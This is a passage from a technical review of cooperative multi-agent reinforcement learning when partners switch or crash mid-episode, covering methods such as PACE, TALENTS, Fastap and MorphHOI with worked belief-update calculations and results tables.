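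Skill still matters, because an agent can fail with a slower partner by misjudging the partner's speed, even if both would divide the work in the same way. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that worked out the best plan for both cooks and revised it after every step. It did very well with a copy of itself but badly with the proxy human, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did better, but one that used the other, similar human model sometimes got stuck in loops.

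### When the partner makes random moves

Another test keeps the training partner but replaces some of its moves. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) replaced the partner's chosen action at each time step, with probability δ, with a fixed one, such as a step in one direction. They divided the agent's return under this noise by its return without it. Their agents estimate values with a linear formula rather than a deep network, so the results show what can happen to a learned policy but don't measure the weakness of deep networks in particular.

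Some of the agents were risk-averse, meaning they judged each option by a pessimistic estimate of what the partner might do. This favours plans that don't depend on the partner's exact move. Gonzales and colleagues compared the risk-averse agents with risk-neutral agents and with agents that computed a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

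In one Stag Hunt experiment, two players on a small grid each bring a stag or a hare. A hare earns 2 points whatever the partner brings, while a stag earns 4 if the partner also brings a stag and nothing otherwise. Strongly risk-averse agents settled on hares and kept most of their return at every noise level because their reward didn't depend on the partner's choice. Less risk-averse agents settled on stags, and their share of the original return dropped sharply as noise increased.

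These curves make the hare hunters look better than they were. Without noise, their team return was about 20, while the least risk-averse agents earned close to 60. So a stag-hunting pair could lose about two thirds of its return before it did worse than a hare-hunting pair that lost nothing.

The comparison is fairer in Overcooked, because agents at different levels of risk aversion earned similar returns without noise. At δ = 0.3, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the less risk-averse, risk-neutral and Nash agents kept less than 40%. Some of this loss was probably unavoidable, since a partner that makes the wrong move up to 30% of the time would slow any team down.

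A noisy partner also still follows its old convention most of the time. At δ = 0.3, the chance that a given five consecutive steps are all noise is about 0.2%. The agent can often recover from a random move by waiting, but waiting doesn't help when its partner does a different job for the whole game.

Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods in Overcooked. Moderately risk-averse agents received two to three times as much reward as their Nash-trained partners. The whole team receives the reward for each delivery, so the difference presumably comes from bonuses for intermediate steps, such as loading the pot, and doesn't show that the pair delivered more soup.

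### What a switch in mid-episode adds

These tests all either change the partner before the episode begins or add noise throughout it. Suppose that at step 200 in the two-cook kitchen, a cook who loads replaces the right cook, who serves. The pair has earned 100 points by then and earns nothing more. Its retained return, the reward with the switch divided by the reward without it, is 50%. The mismatched pair would have scored zero if they had played together from the start, so the 50% only reflects how late the switch came.

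The new partner also takes over a kitchen that it didn't help to arrange. Suppose that in Counter Circuit the old partner passed onions across the counter, while the new one carries them round to the pot. At the switch, the agent is standing at the counter waiting for more onions, and the newcomer has no habit of using the ones already there. The newcomer may never have met this situation in training, because the copies of itself that it trained with never leave onions on the counter. Both cooks may then be in states that neither has learned to handle, even if they would have worked well together from an empty kitchen.

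The state a replacement agent inherits can also help it. A cook that only serves soup scores 20 points immediately if it takes over next to a finished soup. It would have scored nothing if it had started in an empty kitchen with a partner that never loads the pot.

CoMeDi uses a switch of this sort to train its partners, because rewarding a partner for scoring badly with others could teach it to fail on purpose whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state. As Teiletche and colleagues describe it, the partner in training starts an episode with an existing partner, and at a random step a copy of the partner in training replaces the existing one. Only the reward after that step counts, so the partner has to learn to continue from states that a different pair produced. Both cooks follow the same convention after the switch, so the partner learns to recover from an inherited state but not from a clash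 of conventions. The final agent doesn't get this practice, because it learns from games with its own copy and from recordings of each partner playing with that partner's copy.

An experiment could separate the effect of the new partner from the effect of the state the old pair left behind by running each new pair twice, once from the normal starting state and once from the inherited one. A low score from the normal start would point to a clash of conventions or a weak partner, and any further loss in the second run would come from the inherited state.

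## Memory that mixes evidence from the old and the new partner

When a new cook takes over in the middle of a game, the agent's context still contains evidence about the old one, so the agent may keep playing as if the old cook were there until it has seen enough evidence about the new one. How long that takes depends on how the agent stores evidence and how it learned during training to weigh old evidence against new.

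### How a network infers its partner

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates them at every step. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type, each number becomes a weighted average of its old value and a newly computed one:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ

The new value cₜ depends on the latest observation, and the gate zₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the network overwrites. If the gate stays at 0.02, the influence of an observation halves about every 34 steps. The network recomputes the gate at every step, so it could learn to set the gate close to 1 after a surprising observation.

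A context encoder is a separate network that compresses the history into a short vector for the policy. PACE, the agent that Ma and colleagues train over several episodes with the same partner, uses one. The encoder processes each observation and action separately, averages the results within each episode and then averages over episodes.

A transformer keeps a record of each of the last K steps and calculates how much weight to give each one in every decision. If K is 2,000, some of the old partner's moves remain in the record for 2,000 steps after a switch, though the network could learn to give them little weight.

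Training with one partner per episode doesn't teach a network to discount old evidence. Everything in the context comes from the current partner, so a move from 300 steps ago is as informative about that partner as the latest one. An agent that discounted old moves would identify its partner less accurately and get less reward. Training therefore pushes the agent to weigh old and new evidence equally, which is correct in every game it trains on.

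### Fifty observations against three

Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter after a switch. Suppose the partner is either a loader or a server, and at each step it makes a move typical of its own type with 80% probability and one typical of the other type with 20% probability. Each loader-like move the agent sees multiplies the odds that the partner is a loader by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each server-like move divides them by 4.

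Starting from even odds, 50 loader-like moves raise the odds that the partner is a loader to 4⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. If the agent assumes its partner's type is fixed, it then needs 50 server-like moves to get back to even odds.

Real sequences are noisier, but the result is similar. In 50 steps, a loader makes about 40 loader-like moves and 10 server-like ones, so loader-like moves lead by 30. A server then reduces that lead by 0.6 per step on average, so erasing it takes about 50 steps. The agent therefore needs about as long to drop its old belief as it spent with the old partner. If the switch comes halfway through the game, the agent is still undecided at the end.

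Now suppose the agent allows a 1% chance that the partner changes type before each step. If p is the probability that the partner is a loader, the agent first replaces it with

0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

and then applies Bayes' rule as before. This adjustment keeps p from exceeding 99% before any new observation, however long the loader has been there. After 50 loader-like moves, three server-like ones are enough to bring the probability just below one half.

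| Server-like moves since the switch | Probability of a loader, fixed type assumed | Probability of a loader, 1% chance of a switch per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 79.6% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 48.5% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 19.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.3% |

The faster response causes some false alarms. A loader makes three server-like moves in a row with probability 0.8%, which happens two or three times in an average game of 400 steps. Each time, the agent mistakes its partner for a server until one or two ordinary moves correct it.

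### Whether networks do the same

The Bayesian case is only an analogy for a recurrent network or a transformer. Neither has to compute these probabilities, and a hidden state with bounded values is unlikely to represent odds of 10³⁰ to 1. Training doesn't push it to do so, because greater certainty adds no reward once the agent is sure enough to pick the right response. A network may therefore respond to a switch much sooner than the fixed-type calculation suggests. It may also behave erratically, since training almost never includes 50 moves typical of one partner followed by a run typical of another.

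Researchers could test this analogy by varying how long the old partner stays before the switch. If a network accumulates evidence as the fixed-type model does, it should take longer to recover when the old partner has stayed for 200 steps than when it has stayed for 20. If the network instead allows for switches, the length of the old partner's stay should soon stop affecting recovery time.

A simple classifier trained to predict the partner's type from the hidden state could also show whether the state still indicates the old partner while the agent is making mistakes. If old evidence is the cause, clearing the memory at the switch should remove most of the performance loss, and training the same network with switches should shorten recovery. Existing experiments, including Wang and colleagues' switch test of their transformer agent CooT, cover some of these tests.

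### Clearing the memory

Ma and colleagues tested PACE in their version of Overcooked, with a partner that changes between episodes. A counter splits the kitchen, and the agent prepares dishes on the left while its partner delivers them on the right. Each partner touches only the ingredients and dishes of its favourite among nine recipes. A wall hides half of the kitchen, so the agent may have to walk round it to see what its partner is doing. The agent plays five episodes with one partner and five with another, without being told when the partner changes.

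PACE's encoder is badly suited to such a change because it gives every episode equal weight. In the new partner's first episode, five sixths of the average still describes the old partner, and even in the tenth and last episode, half of it does. Averaging also discards the order of the episodes, so even with more training the encoder could not learn to favour recent ones unless the observations themselves indicated the time. A GRU that overweights old evidence does not have this architectural limit and could learn to give that evidence less weight.

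Ma and colleagues therefore added a rule outside the network. The agent empties its context after episode i if its result Rᵢ satisfies

Rᵢ < 0.8 × (best result so far) + 0.2 × (worst result so far)

For example, if the best result is 1 and the worst is 0.5, any result below 0.9 triggers the rule. The agent then starts exploring as if it had just met its partner.

Ma and colleagues compared PACE with two recurrent agents that also remember earlier episodes. The "Generalist" learned only from reward, while LIAMX also learned to predict its partner's observations and actions. The table shows average success rates, and the last column is the rate with a partner switch divided by the rate without one.

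| Agent | Same partner throughout | Partner switch after five episodes | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.553 | 0.435 | 79% |
| Generalist | 0.111 | 0.120 | 108% |
| LIAMX | 0.099 | 0.116 | 117% |

PACE retains the smallest share of its score after the switch, but it is the only agent that cooperates well. The other two lose nothing because they had hardly adapted to the first partner, so their scores are not evidence of what recurrent memory does after a switch. They may also have had little chance to learn from earlier episodes, because the researchers cut off the learning signal every 20 steps during training and an episode lasts dozens of steps.

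Some of PACE's loss occurs because it can detect a change of partner only after a bad episode. A perfectly timed reset would give the agent two fresh runs of five episodes, and a success rate of 0.553 again. If instead the first episode with the new partner fails completely and the other four go as well as usual, the average over all ten is about 0.50. The remaining gap between 0.50 and 0.435 may come from missed or unnecessary resets, and from having one episode fewer in which to improve.

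The agent's recovery after its context was cleared rules out the explanation that it had no good response to the new partner. But Ma and colleagues report no run in which the agent kept its old context after the switch. Without that comparison, the test shows that the agent can recover after clearing, but it can't measure how much harm the old evidence would have done.

Old evidence may also stop the agent from looking for more. In training, PACE earns a bonus when its context lets a classifier identify the partner, which encourages it to go and look behind the wall. Without this bonus, success with an unchanging partner falls from 0.553 to 0.173. The trained agent makes this trip only about once in five episodes. An agent already confident about its old partner may therefore not look again after a switch. It may keep making the old partner's favourite dish while the new partner, which wants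 a different one, stands still and reveals almost nothing.

A rule based on falling reward can also miss a change of partner. If a better partner replaces a poor one and the agent's old response earns the same reward with both, the rule does not detect the change, although a new response could earn much more. When the partner changes within an episode, the case for which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues designed their agent Fastap, the score for the whole episode arrives too late for the agent to adapt before it ends.

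### Letting old evidence fade

An agent can discount old evidence at every step instead of waiting for a sign of trouble. *RAPID* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2015) does this for teammates whose goals change during a game. It is another exception to Ravula and colleagues' 2019 claim that all past work assumed a fixed type.

In their game, Cops and Robbers, two cops move through a maze and must reach the same robber at the same moment. One cop is a scripted teammate that may switch to another robber. The other plans its moves with a search algorithm, not a trained network, and keeps a probability for each robber the teammate might be chasing. After the usual update, RAPID mixes these probabilities with the uniform ones it started from:

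new belief = β × starting belief + (1 − β) × updated belief

No robber's probability can then fall close to zero, so a few moves can make an unlikely target the most likely one. Sarratt and Jhala set β to 0.85. If they used the formula as printed, evidence gets only 15% of the weight, and the belief depends almost entirely on the teammate's last move or two.

Sarratt and Jhala compared RAPID with an ordinary Bayesian update in five mazes. With teammates that switched targets, RAPID recognised the new target significantly sooner in six of ten cases. In one maze, it needed 1 step on average, while the Bayesian agent needed 5. But in four of fifteen cases, the Bayesian agent had the right target significantly more often, perhaps because the 10% of random moves in the teammate's behaviour misled RAPID more easily.

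RAPID's teams also caught a robber in significantly fewer steps in nine of fifteen cases, and in significantly more steps in one. Three of those nine involved a teammate that never switched, so some of the benefit is unrelated to changing partners. It may come from recovering sooner from a wrong first guess. Steps to capture also measure the quality of an agent's belief only roughly, since an agent that always knew the teammate's target took longer than RAPID in nine of the fifteen cases.

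*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* combines a similar update with deep reinforcement learning. For its agent, TALENTS, a network learns from other agents' recorded games to represent each player's style as a point in a small space, and an algorithm groups these points into K strategies. TALENTS then trains with a generated partner that follows one strategy for the whole episode, and TALENTS receives a label for that strategy.

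During testing nobody supplies the label, so the agent has to infer it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* does this with the fixed-share algorithm, which gives each strategy c a weight w_c and repeats three steps:

1. Each strategy predicts the partner's next action. Its loss ℓ_c is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the partner actually took.
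2. The algorithm multiplies w_c by exp(−ηℓ_c), where η sets how strongly each observation counts, and rescales the weights to sum to one.
3. It then replaces each weight with (1 − α)w_c + α/K, so that every strategy gets an equal share of a fraction α of the total.

The agent plays its response to whichever strategy has the largest weight. With two strategies, η = 1 and α = 0.02, the weights match those from the earlier calculation with a 1% chance of a switch. With α = 0 and η = 1, they match those from the calculation that assumes a fixed type.

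TALENTS uses α = 0.4 and η = 0.2, so it discounts the past much faster than the example did. Without new evidence, a strategy's lead shrinks by 40% per step and falls below 1% of its original size after ten steps, which is one second of play at the speed used with people. The algorithm's theoretical guarantee assumes a well-chosen α, and one switch in 2,400 steps would require a far smaller value. The guarantee also covers how well the weights track the partner's actions, not whether the team delivers more soup.

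TALENTS scored lower without the sharing step in the Overcooked test where the partner switched at step 1,200. Without that step, it did not update its belief to match the new partner.

This comparison is better evidence of how old observations affect adaptation than PACE's test, because the two versions differ only in how they carry those observations forward. The policy has no other record of the partner. It adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each action according to the inferred strategy, so its behaviour can change as soon as that inference does. But the belief here comes from an explicit formula, and a network with learned memory might respond differently.

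The same paper compares TALENTS with PACE when each has only one episode to learn about its partner. TALENTS averages 606 points and PACE averages 313, slightly less than the 344 of an agent that learned one response to a whole population of partners. The paper attributes PACE's result to its need for several episodes to form its belief. Fixed share is probably not the only reason TALENTS does better, because E3T, a self-play agent with a module that predicts its partner's actions, scores 549 without it.

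### Agents that barely use the evidence

Discounting old evidence helps only an agent that uses evidence about its partner in the first place. Whether training teaches this depends on how much reward the information is worth. If J(π, ψ) is the expected return of policy π with partner ψ, the most an agent could gain by knowing its partner is

E_ψ[ max_π J(π, ψ) ] − max_π E_ψ[ J(π, ψ) ]

The left-hand term is the average return of an agent that plays the best response to each partner. The right-hand term is the return of the best single policy for all of them. In the two-cook kitchen, where the right cook is equally likely to load or serve, the difference is 200 − 100 = 100 points. If one policy works equally well with every training partner, the difference is zero, and remembering anything about the partner does not increase the agent's return.

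Even a large difference may not be enough. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested transformers meant to improve during play just by reading their own history. They trained these transformers on records of beginners learning Overcooked, each with one of 80 trained teammates. One method, Algorithm Distillation, teaches the transformer to predict the beginner's next action, in the hope that it will also reproduce the beginner's improvement. The other, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, predicts what an expert would do given the history so far.

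Each transformer played 100 episodes with each scripted teammate, which gave it plenty of time to learn about its partner. The teammate's policy never changed, so this was not a switch test. Returns stayed almost flat from the first episode to the last. Averaged over six familiar kitchens and four kinds of teammate, Algorithm Distillation scored 8.1 points, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and an agent that moved at random both scored 7.4.

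The random agent did so well because the most self-sufficient teammates did most of the work. In four of the six kitchens, teams with such a teammate scored 40 points when the partner was either transformer and 35 to 40 when it was the random agent. In one of the other two, both transformers averaged less than zero, because this version of the game penalises wrong deliveries. In the last, both clearly beat the random agent, so they had learned something about cooking.

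The agents see only a small part of the kitchen, so they might have missed what their teammates were doing. Jing and colleagues therefore also gave the transformers the teammate's past actions. In the kitchen with negative scores, the average rose from −7.9 to −3.6 for Algorithm Distillation and from −15.9 to −11.8 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, both still below the random agent's score of zero. In the other two kitchens they tested, the averages changed by little more than a point. Changing the window length between 250 and 2,000 steps had no consistent effect, larger models scored modestly higher, and replacing the transformer's memory with a GRU made little difference.

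Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer a partner's policy from its behaviour. The training data may be part of the problem. Much of the improvement in a beginner's record probably comes from learning to cook, which looks similar whoever the partner is. A transformer could therefore predict the records fairly well without identifying the partner. The test partners also followed scripts, whereas all the training partners were trained agents, so the transformers may have learned cues that were uninformative about the new partners.

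An agent of this kind has no belief about the old partner. If it fails after a switch, clearing its memory won't help, because it would have failed just as badly if it had played with the new partner from the start.

### Recognising a partner without a good response

Inferring the partner may also be of limited use on its own. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) trained teams to fight scripted enemies in SMAX, a simplified simulation of StarCraft battles. The teammates train together and stay the same, while the enemies' strategy and starting distance vary between episodes. Within an episode, the enemies react to the team but keep the same strategy, so no evidence in the context is out of date.

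Kim and colleagues added a recurrent context encoder to a standard algorithm, MAPPO. The encoder learns to infer the kind of enemy from the history of the episode. They compared this version with plain MAPPO and with their own method, LEICA. LEICA also infers a context, but it adds a reward for actions that change the team's own state, such as its positions, in ways that a learned model estimates will influence the enemies' later moves. As training goes on, LEICA gives more weight to changes that affect the team's expected return. The table shows the average percentage of battles won across five scenarios and three sizes of training set.

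| Method | Enemies seen in training | New enemies |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 61.0 | 34.5 |
| MAPPO with context encoder | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| LEICA | 78.2 | 59.5 |

The encoder helped most when the team trained on only three enemy configurations, raising the win rate against new enemies from 66.5% to 75.2%. With 30 training configurations, the rate rose only from 17.2% to 18.2%. When Kim and colleagues removed the additional reward from LEICA but kept its context encoders, the win rate against new enemies in the tests with ten training configurations fell from 56.5% to 28.1%, not far above plain MAPPO's 19.7%.

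Without the additional reward, the win rate against familiar enemies also fell, from 76.0% to 59.4%. So the teams that relied on context alone had not found the best responses even to the enemies they trained with. They may have lost to new enemies because they misidentified them, or because they recognised them but had no good response, and a win rate can't distinguish between the two.

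## Teammates replaced within an episode

Fastap, an agent that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, plays games in which its teammates are replaced every few steps, with no signal that this has happened. Unlike PACE, it has no rule for clearing its memory, so its networks have to detect each replacement themselves. Its training apparently included no replacements, so it can be used to test whether an agent needs to train with them in order to handle them.

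### A countdown to the next team

Zhang and colleagues call their setting an open Dec-POMDP. A Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process) is the usual model of a team whose members share a reward but each see only part of the state. "Open" means teammates can join and leave. The learning algorithm controls some of the agents, and the others come from a pool of teammates with their own policies.

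The environment draws a waiting time u along with each set of teammates. The waiting time falls by one at every step, and when it reaches zero, the next set replaces the current one.

The most detailed results come from a foraging game on a 6 × 6 grid with three pieces of food. Two controlled agents play with one or two teammates for 25 steps. Every agent and every piece of food has a level, and a group can collect a piece only if its members' levels add up to at least the food's level. Collecting a piece generally takes three agents, so the controlled pair needs help. Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. The return is the share of the food collected, weighted by level, so a perfect game scores 1.

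In the main test, u is a random whole number from 5 to 8, which gives three or four replacements per game.

### Teaching the context to settle quickly

Fastap needs a varied pool of training teammates, but two groups that play alike require the same response. Zhang and colleagues therefore train groups a few at a time and sort them into clusters. One network compresses a group's recorded games into a short vector, and another predicts the group's actions from that vector and the game states.

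The algorithm sorts groups using the Chinese restaurant process, which favors larger clusters. The k-th group joins a cluster of n groups with prior probability n/(k − 1 + α) and starts a new cluster with probability α/(k − 1 + α). In the foraging game, α is 0.5. If the first eight groups form clusters of five, two and one, the ninth has prior probabilities of 59%, 24% and 12% of joining them and 6% of starting its own. The algorithm multiplies each prior by how well the cluster's average vector predicts the new group's actions, and picks the option with the highest product.

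Each controlled agent then has a recurrent encoder that turns its own observations and actions into a context, which the agent's Q-network takes as an input. During training there is also a global encoder, which receives the full state and everybody's actions. It minimises the usual Q-learning error plus the following loss:

L = Σₘ E[ ‖zₜᵐ − z̄ᵐ‖² ] − log det R

Here zₜᵐ is the context at step t of a game with teammates from cluster m, and z̄ᵐ is a running average of the contexts for that cluster. The squared distance between them counts at every step, so an encoder that takes ten steps to recognise its teammates is penalised for all ten. An encoder could avoid this by giving every cluster the same context, but the second term prevents that. R is a table of similarities between clusters, with entries exp(−κ‖z̄ⁱ − z̄ʲ‖²). For two clusters at distance d, −log det R equals −log(1 − exp(−2κd²)).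 With κ = 80, as Zhang and colleagues set it, this equals 1.11 at a distance of 0.05, 0.23 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.2.

The agents' own encoders minimise a similar loss. They also learn to match the information in the global context and to reconstruct what the teammates observed and did.

In the one test game for which Zhang and colleagues plot the context, the context from Fastap's encoder jumped when the teammates changed and stayed flat in between. The loss does not obviously train an encoder to do this. If the teammates stay the same throughout each training game, the loss is lowest for an encoder that settles in the first few steps and then ignores all later evidence, so it would miss every replacement. One possible reason Fastap's encoder still responded is that an encoder must react strongly to a few observations to settle early, and a recurrent network applies the same weights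 at step 15 as at step 1, so it may react as strongly to new teammates later.

### How much Fastap keeps

Zhang and colleagues compared Fastap with six alternatives in the foraging game. All of them build on QMIX, a method that trains a Q-network for each agent together with a network that combines their values into one value for the team. LIAM adds an encoder that predicts the teammates' observations and actions. Fastap takes its settling loss from ESCP, which was originally a single-agent method. PEARL, also a single-agent method, infers a description of the task from recent experience. ODITS has a global and a local encoder, like Fastap, but it was designed for teammates that change between episodes.

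| Method | Same teammates throughout | New teammates every 5–8 steps | Share retained | New teammates every 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastap | 0.642 | 0.562 | 88% | 0.567 |
| Fastap without clusters | 0.594 | 0.400 | 67% | 0.444 |
| LIAM | 0.597 | 0.415 | 70% | 0.454 |
| ESCP | 0.618 | 0.404 | 65% | 0.556 |
| PEARL | 0.507 | 0.288 | 57% | 0.333 |
| ODITS | 0.637 | 0.352 | 55% | 0.487 |
| QMIX | 0.569 | 0.306 | 54% | 0.444 |

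Fastap and ODITS earn almost the same return when their teammates stay constant. When teammates are replaced every 5–8 steps, Fastap keeps seven eighths of that return, while ODITS keeps little more than half.

Much of that advantage comes from clustering, without which Fastap does no better than ESCP when teammates change. Without clustering, every group counts as its own type, so the loss pushes the contexts of near-identical groups apart, and small differences in behaviour can switch the context from one value to another. Zhang and colleagues found that this version still reacted quickly to new teammates, but that its context was unstable while the teammates stayed the same.

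The last column is a reason for caution. Waiting times of 5–8 and 6–7 steps have the same average, 6.5, so the scores should be similar. Fastap's scores are similar, but ESCP's score rises from 0.404 to 0.556, almost closing the gap with Fastap. The standard deviations are at most 0.04 in the first two score columns but reach 0.31 at the other switching rates, perhaps because those scores come from fewer games. When the waiting time ranged from 2 to 9 steps, ESCP scored slightly higher than Fastap (0.514 against 0.484).

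Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison in three other games. In one, three predators chase a faster prey, and one predator's policy changes. In another, up to four agents spread out over four landmarks without colliding. The third is a StarCraft battle in which seven controlled units and three teammates fight 14 enemies. Every method lost reward when teammates changed. Fastap scored highest in all the games and lost the least in most of them. In the foraging game, removing the clusters hurt performance most, while in the predator game, removing the link between the local and global contexts did.

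None of these games includes an agent that knows its current teammates, so we can't tell how much of Fastap's 12% loss was avoidable. Some of it was probably unavoidable, because teammates may be replaced just as they are about to help collect a piece of food, and the new ones may head for different food. When teammates changed every three steps, Fastap's score fell to 0.384, and even an agent with that knowledge would have struggled.

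The test also requires little memory, because each group of teammates stays for at most eight steps and provides little evidence about itself in that time. Replacing a team that had played together for 200 steps would be a harder test.

### Did Fastap train with replacements?

The pseudocode in the supplement by Zhang and colleagues samples a group of teammates at the start of each training episode and keeps it to the end. The countdown appears only in the testing procedure, and the main text places sudden changes only in evaluation. But the main text also gives 5–8 steps as the distribution "during training" and describes an experiment in which agents train with replacements every 5–8 steps, then continue with replacements every 3–6 steps. That experiment makes no sense if training contains no replacements. The pseudocode is the most explicit account and probably describes the main experiment,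 though only the training code could confirm this.

If the pseudocode is right, an agent can keep most of its reward when teammates are replaced, even if it never saw replacements in training. Plain QMIX trained on the same sort of games and lost 46%, so the lack of replacements in training doesn't determine the size of the loss. The loss depends heavily on what the encoder learns from those games.

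This still doesn't show that practice is useless. The experiment lacks a second copy of each method, trained with the countdown running. If plain QMIX then lost only 15%, for example, a more varied training schedule would help as much as Fastap's clusters and losses. If the other reading of the text is right, the experiment shows only that Fastap copes well with something it has practised.

The design isolates the effect of replacement better than a test with strangers does. The same trained agent plays with and without replacements, so as long as both tests draw on the same pool of teammates, the difference between the two scores comes from the replacements and not from unfamiliar partners.

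### Training with a team that comes and goes

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2021) trains a single agent alongside teammates that can enter or leave at any step. In its model, the same rule produces the next state and the next team, so the values the agent learns include the reward it can expect after a change, like the term W in the value equation for a partner that may switch.

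Each teammate keeps the same policy from entry to exit, so the training covers replacement but not a teammate that changes its policy while present. The agent also sees the whole state and everyone's past actions, so it can see when one teammate leaves and another enters, and only has to work out how the newcomer plays.

A recurrent network produces a separate type vector for each teammate. This may avoid much of the problem of mixing evidence from different teammates, since presumably a newcomer's record starts empty and a departing teammate's record is discarded.

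The agent then needs a value function for a team of any size. Rahman and colleagues build it from one term for each agent and one for each pair of agents:

Q(s, a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ | s) + Σⱼ≠ₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ | s)

When a teammate leaves, its terms drop out of the sum, and the rest of the formula still applies. The agent doesn't know what its teammates will do, so another network predicts the probabilities of their actions, and the agent averages Q over them before choosing its own action. In a team of five with five actions each, averaging directly would involve up to 3,125 combinations of actions, but the sum has terms for only five agents and ten pairs.

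The separate terms also help the agent learn from a reward that others earned. If a teammate collects the food while the agent walks in circles, ordinary Q-learning raises the value of walking in circles, whereas this network can assign the reward to the teammate's term.

Rahman and colleagues tested two versions of the method in a foraging game, a hunting game called Wolfpack, and FortAttack. In most tasks, both versions earned significantly more than other architectures, such as networks that take the predicted actions as an extra input. They also coped better with team sizes they had not trained on. Because the experiments compared architectures, they show which designs learn well from a changing team, but not how much an agent gains from training with one. Zhang and colleagues note that the method needs a view of the whole game and controls only one agent, so it doesn't carry over directly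 to their setting.

### When a partner stops working

*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) directly compares training with and without partner failures. A crashed agent either stands still or moves at random. In these experiments, the crash lasts from the start of an episode to the end, so the partner doesn't change during play.

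Their simplest example has two agents and two buttons on a 10 × 10 grid. The game ends once the agents have touched both buttons, or after 20 steps. Each step subtracts 1 point, and each button adds 5. After ordinary training with QMIX, each agent takes the shortest path to the nearer button. When one agent crashes, the other still touches its own button but wanders until time runs out without trying the other button. An agent that encountered crashes during training goes on to touch both.

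The agents could avoid this failure without recognising the partner. They see only their own location, but one simple policy works in every case: touch the near button, then walk to the far one. The detour wastes little time if the partner is working, because the game soon ends, and it completes the task if the partner isn't. The ordinary agent lacks this policy because its training games usually ended soon after it reached its button, so it had little reason to learn what to do next. Similarly, an agent trained with tit-for-tat never learns how to treat an unprovoked defector.

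The result should also hold if a partner crashes mid-game, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this. An agent that sees only its own location has the same experience whether its partner failed at step 0 or step 3, provided the partner had not yet reached its button.

In StarCraft battles, the crashed units moved at random. Zhao and colleagues compared QMIX with a version in which a "coach" adjusts the crash rate during training. If the team performs above a threshold, the coach moves the rate a small fraction of the way towards 100%. Otherwise, it moves the rate the same fraction of the way towards 0%. For example, if the crash rate is 10% and the fraction is 0.3%, the rate either rises by 0.27 percentage points or falls by 0.03. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

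| Battle | QMIX, 1% crash rate | QMIX, 10% | Coached, 1% | Coached, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0 | 56.9 | 88.6 | 79.2 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.3 | 43.6 | 88.0 | 51.7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1 | 71.6 | 94.2 | 81.1 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6 | 68.6 | 93.9 | 71.3 |

The coached teams won more often everywhere, but not always because they handled crashes better. In the first battle, they led by 21.6 points at a crash rate of 1%. With three units, only about 3% of those games contain a crash, so nearly all of the lead must come from games in which every unit worked. Training with crashes seems to have made the team better at ordinary play, perhaps because it had to find less fragile tactics. QMIX's results in this battle also varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 15.5).

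The drop between the two crash rates is a better measure of tolerance. Averaged over the four battles, QMIX lost 23.6 points and the coached teams lost 20.4. The difference was large only with the Marines, where QMIX lost 22.5 points and the coached teams lost 13.1. Some loss is unavoidable, since a unit that moves at random is little help in a fight. But a crash can also disrupt units that still work. In one game with Marines, Zhao and colleagues saw a healthy unit stop acting sensibly because the unit next to it was moving at random. They attribute the coached teams' smaller losses to their agents being used to such odd observations.

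Training with crashes did not always help. In tests with a 1% crash rate, Marines trained at a constant 1% rate won 86.9% of battles, while Marines trained without crashes won 94.1%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that rare crashes mostly added noise to an easy task.

### Reading the team afresh at every step

An agent that keeps almost no record of the past has little to unlearn when a teammate leaves. In *One Policy, Many Bodies*, Cao, An and colleagues (2026) train simulated humanoids with different heights, strengths and joints to carry a table together. Each humanoid acts on its own observations, but all run the same policy, called MorphHOI.

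The policy receives the current state of the table, the target and every teammate, and a description of each teammate's body. Its record of teammates' movements covers only about the last fifth of a second. An algorithm matches the agents to 16 points around the table's rim thirty times a second, based on where everyone stands and what each body can do. If a carrier leaves, the algorithm divides the rim among the remaining carriers at its next update.

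Each training episode had a team of two, three or four, and no member joined or left before the episode ended. In fixed teams of familiar bodies, the policy delivered the table in 96.7% of episodes with two carriers, 94.5% with four and 87.8% with eight.

Cao and colleagues then show two cases in which the team changes during a carry, with the policy unchanged. In one, three humanoids are carrying a round table when a fourth appears five metres away. It walks over and grips the rim about three seconds later, and the four put the table down together. In the other, one of five carriers lets go and walks away, and the remaining four keep carrying.

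These are two demonstrations, with no success rate over repeated trials. The newcomer runs the same policy as the rest of the team, so no agent has to adapt to an unfamiliar convention. The task also suits an agent with a short memory, because everything it needs to know about its teammates is either visible or given to it. In Overcooked, by contrast, one observation of a cook standing near the pot may not be enough to tell whether that cook loads or serves.

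Within those limits, the demonstrations agree with the more explicit reading of the Fastap experiment. In both cases, the team never changed during a training episode, yet the agents could cope with changes during a test. MorphHOI can do this because its input describes the current team, while Fastap infers the team from a recurrent memory.

### New teammates only at the start
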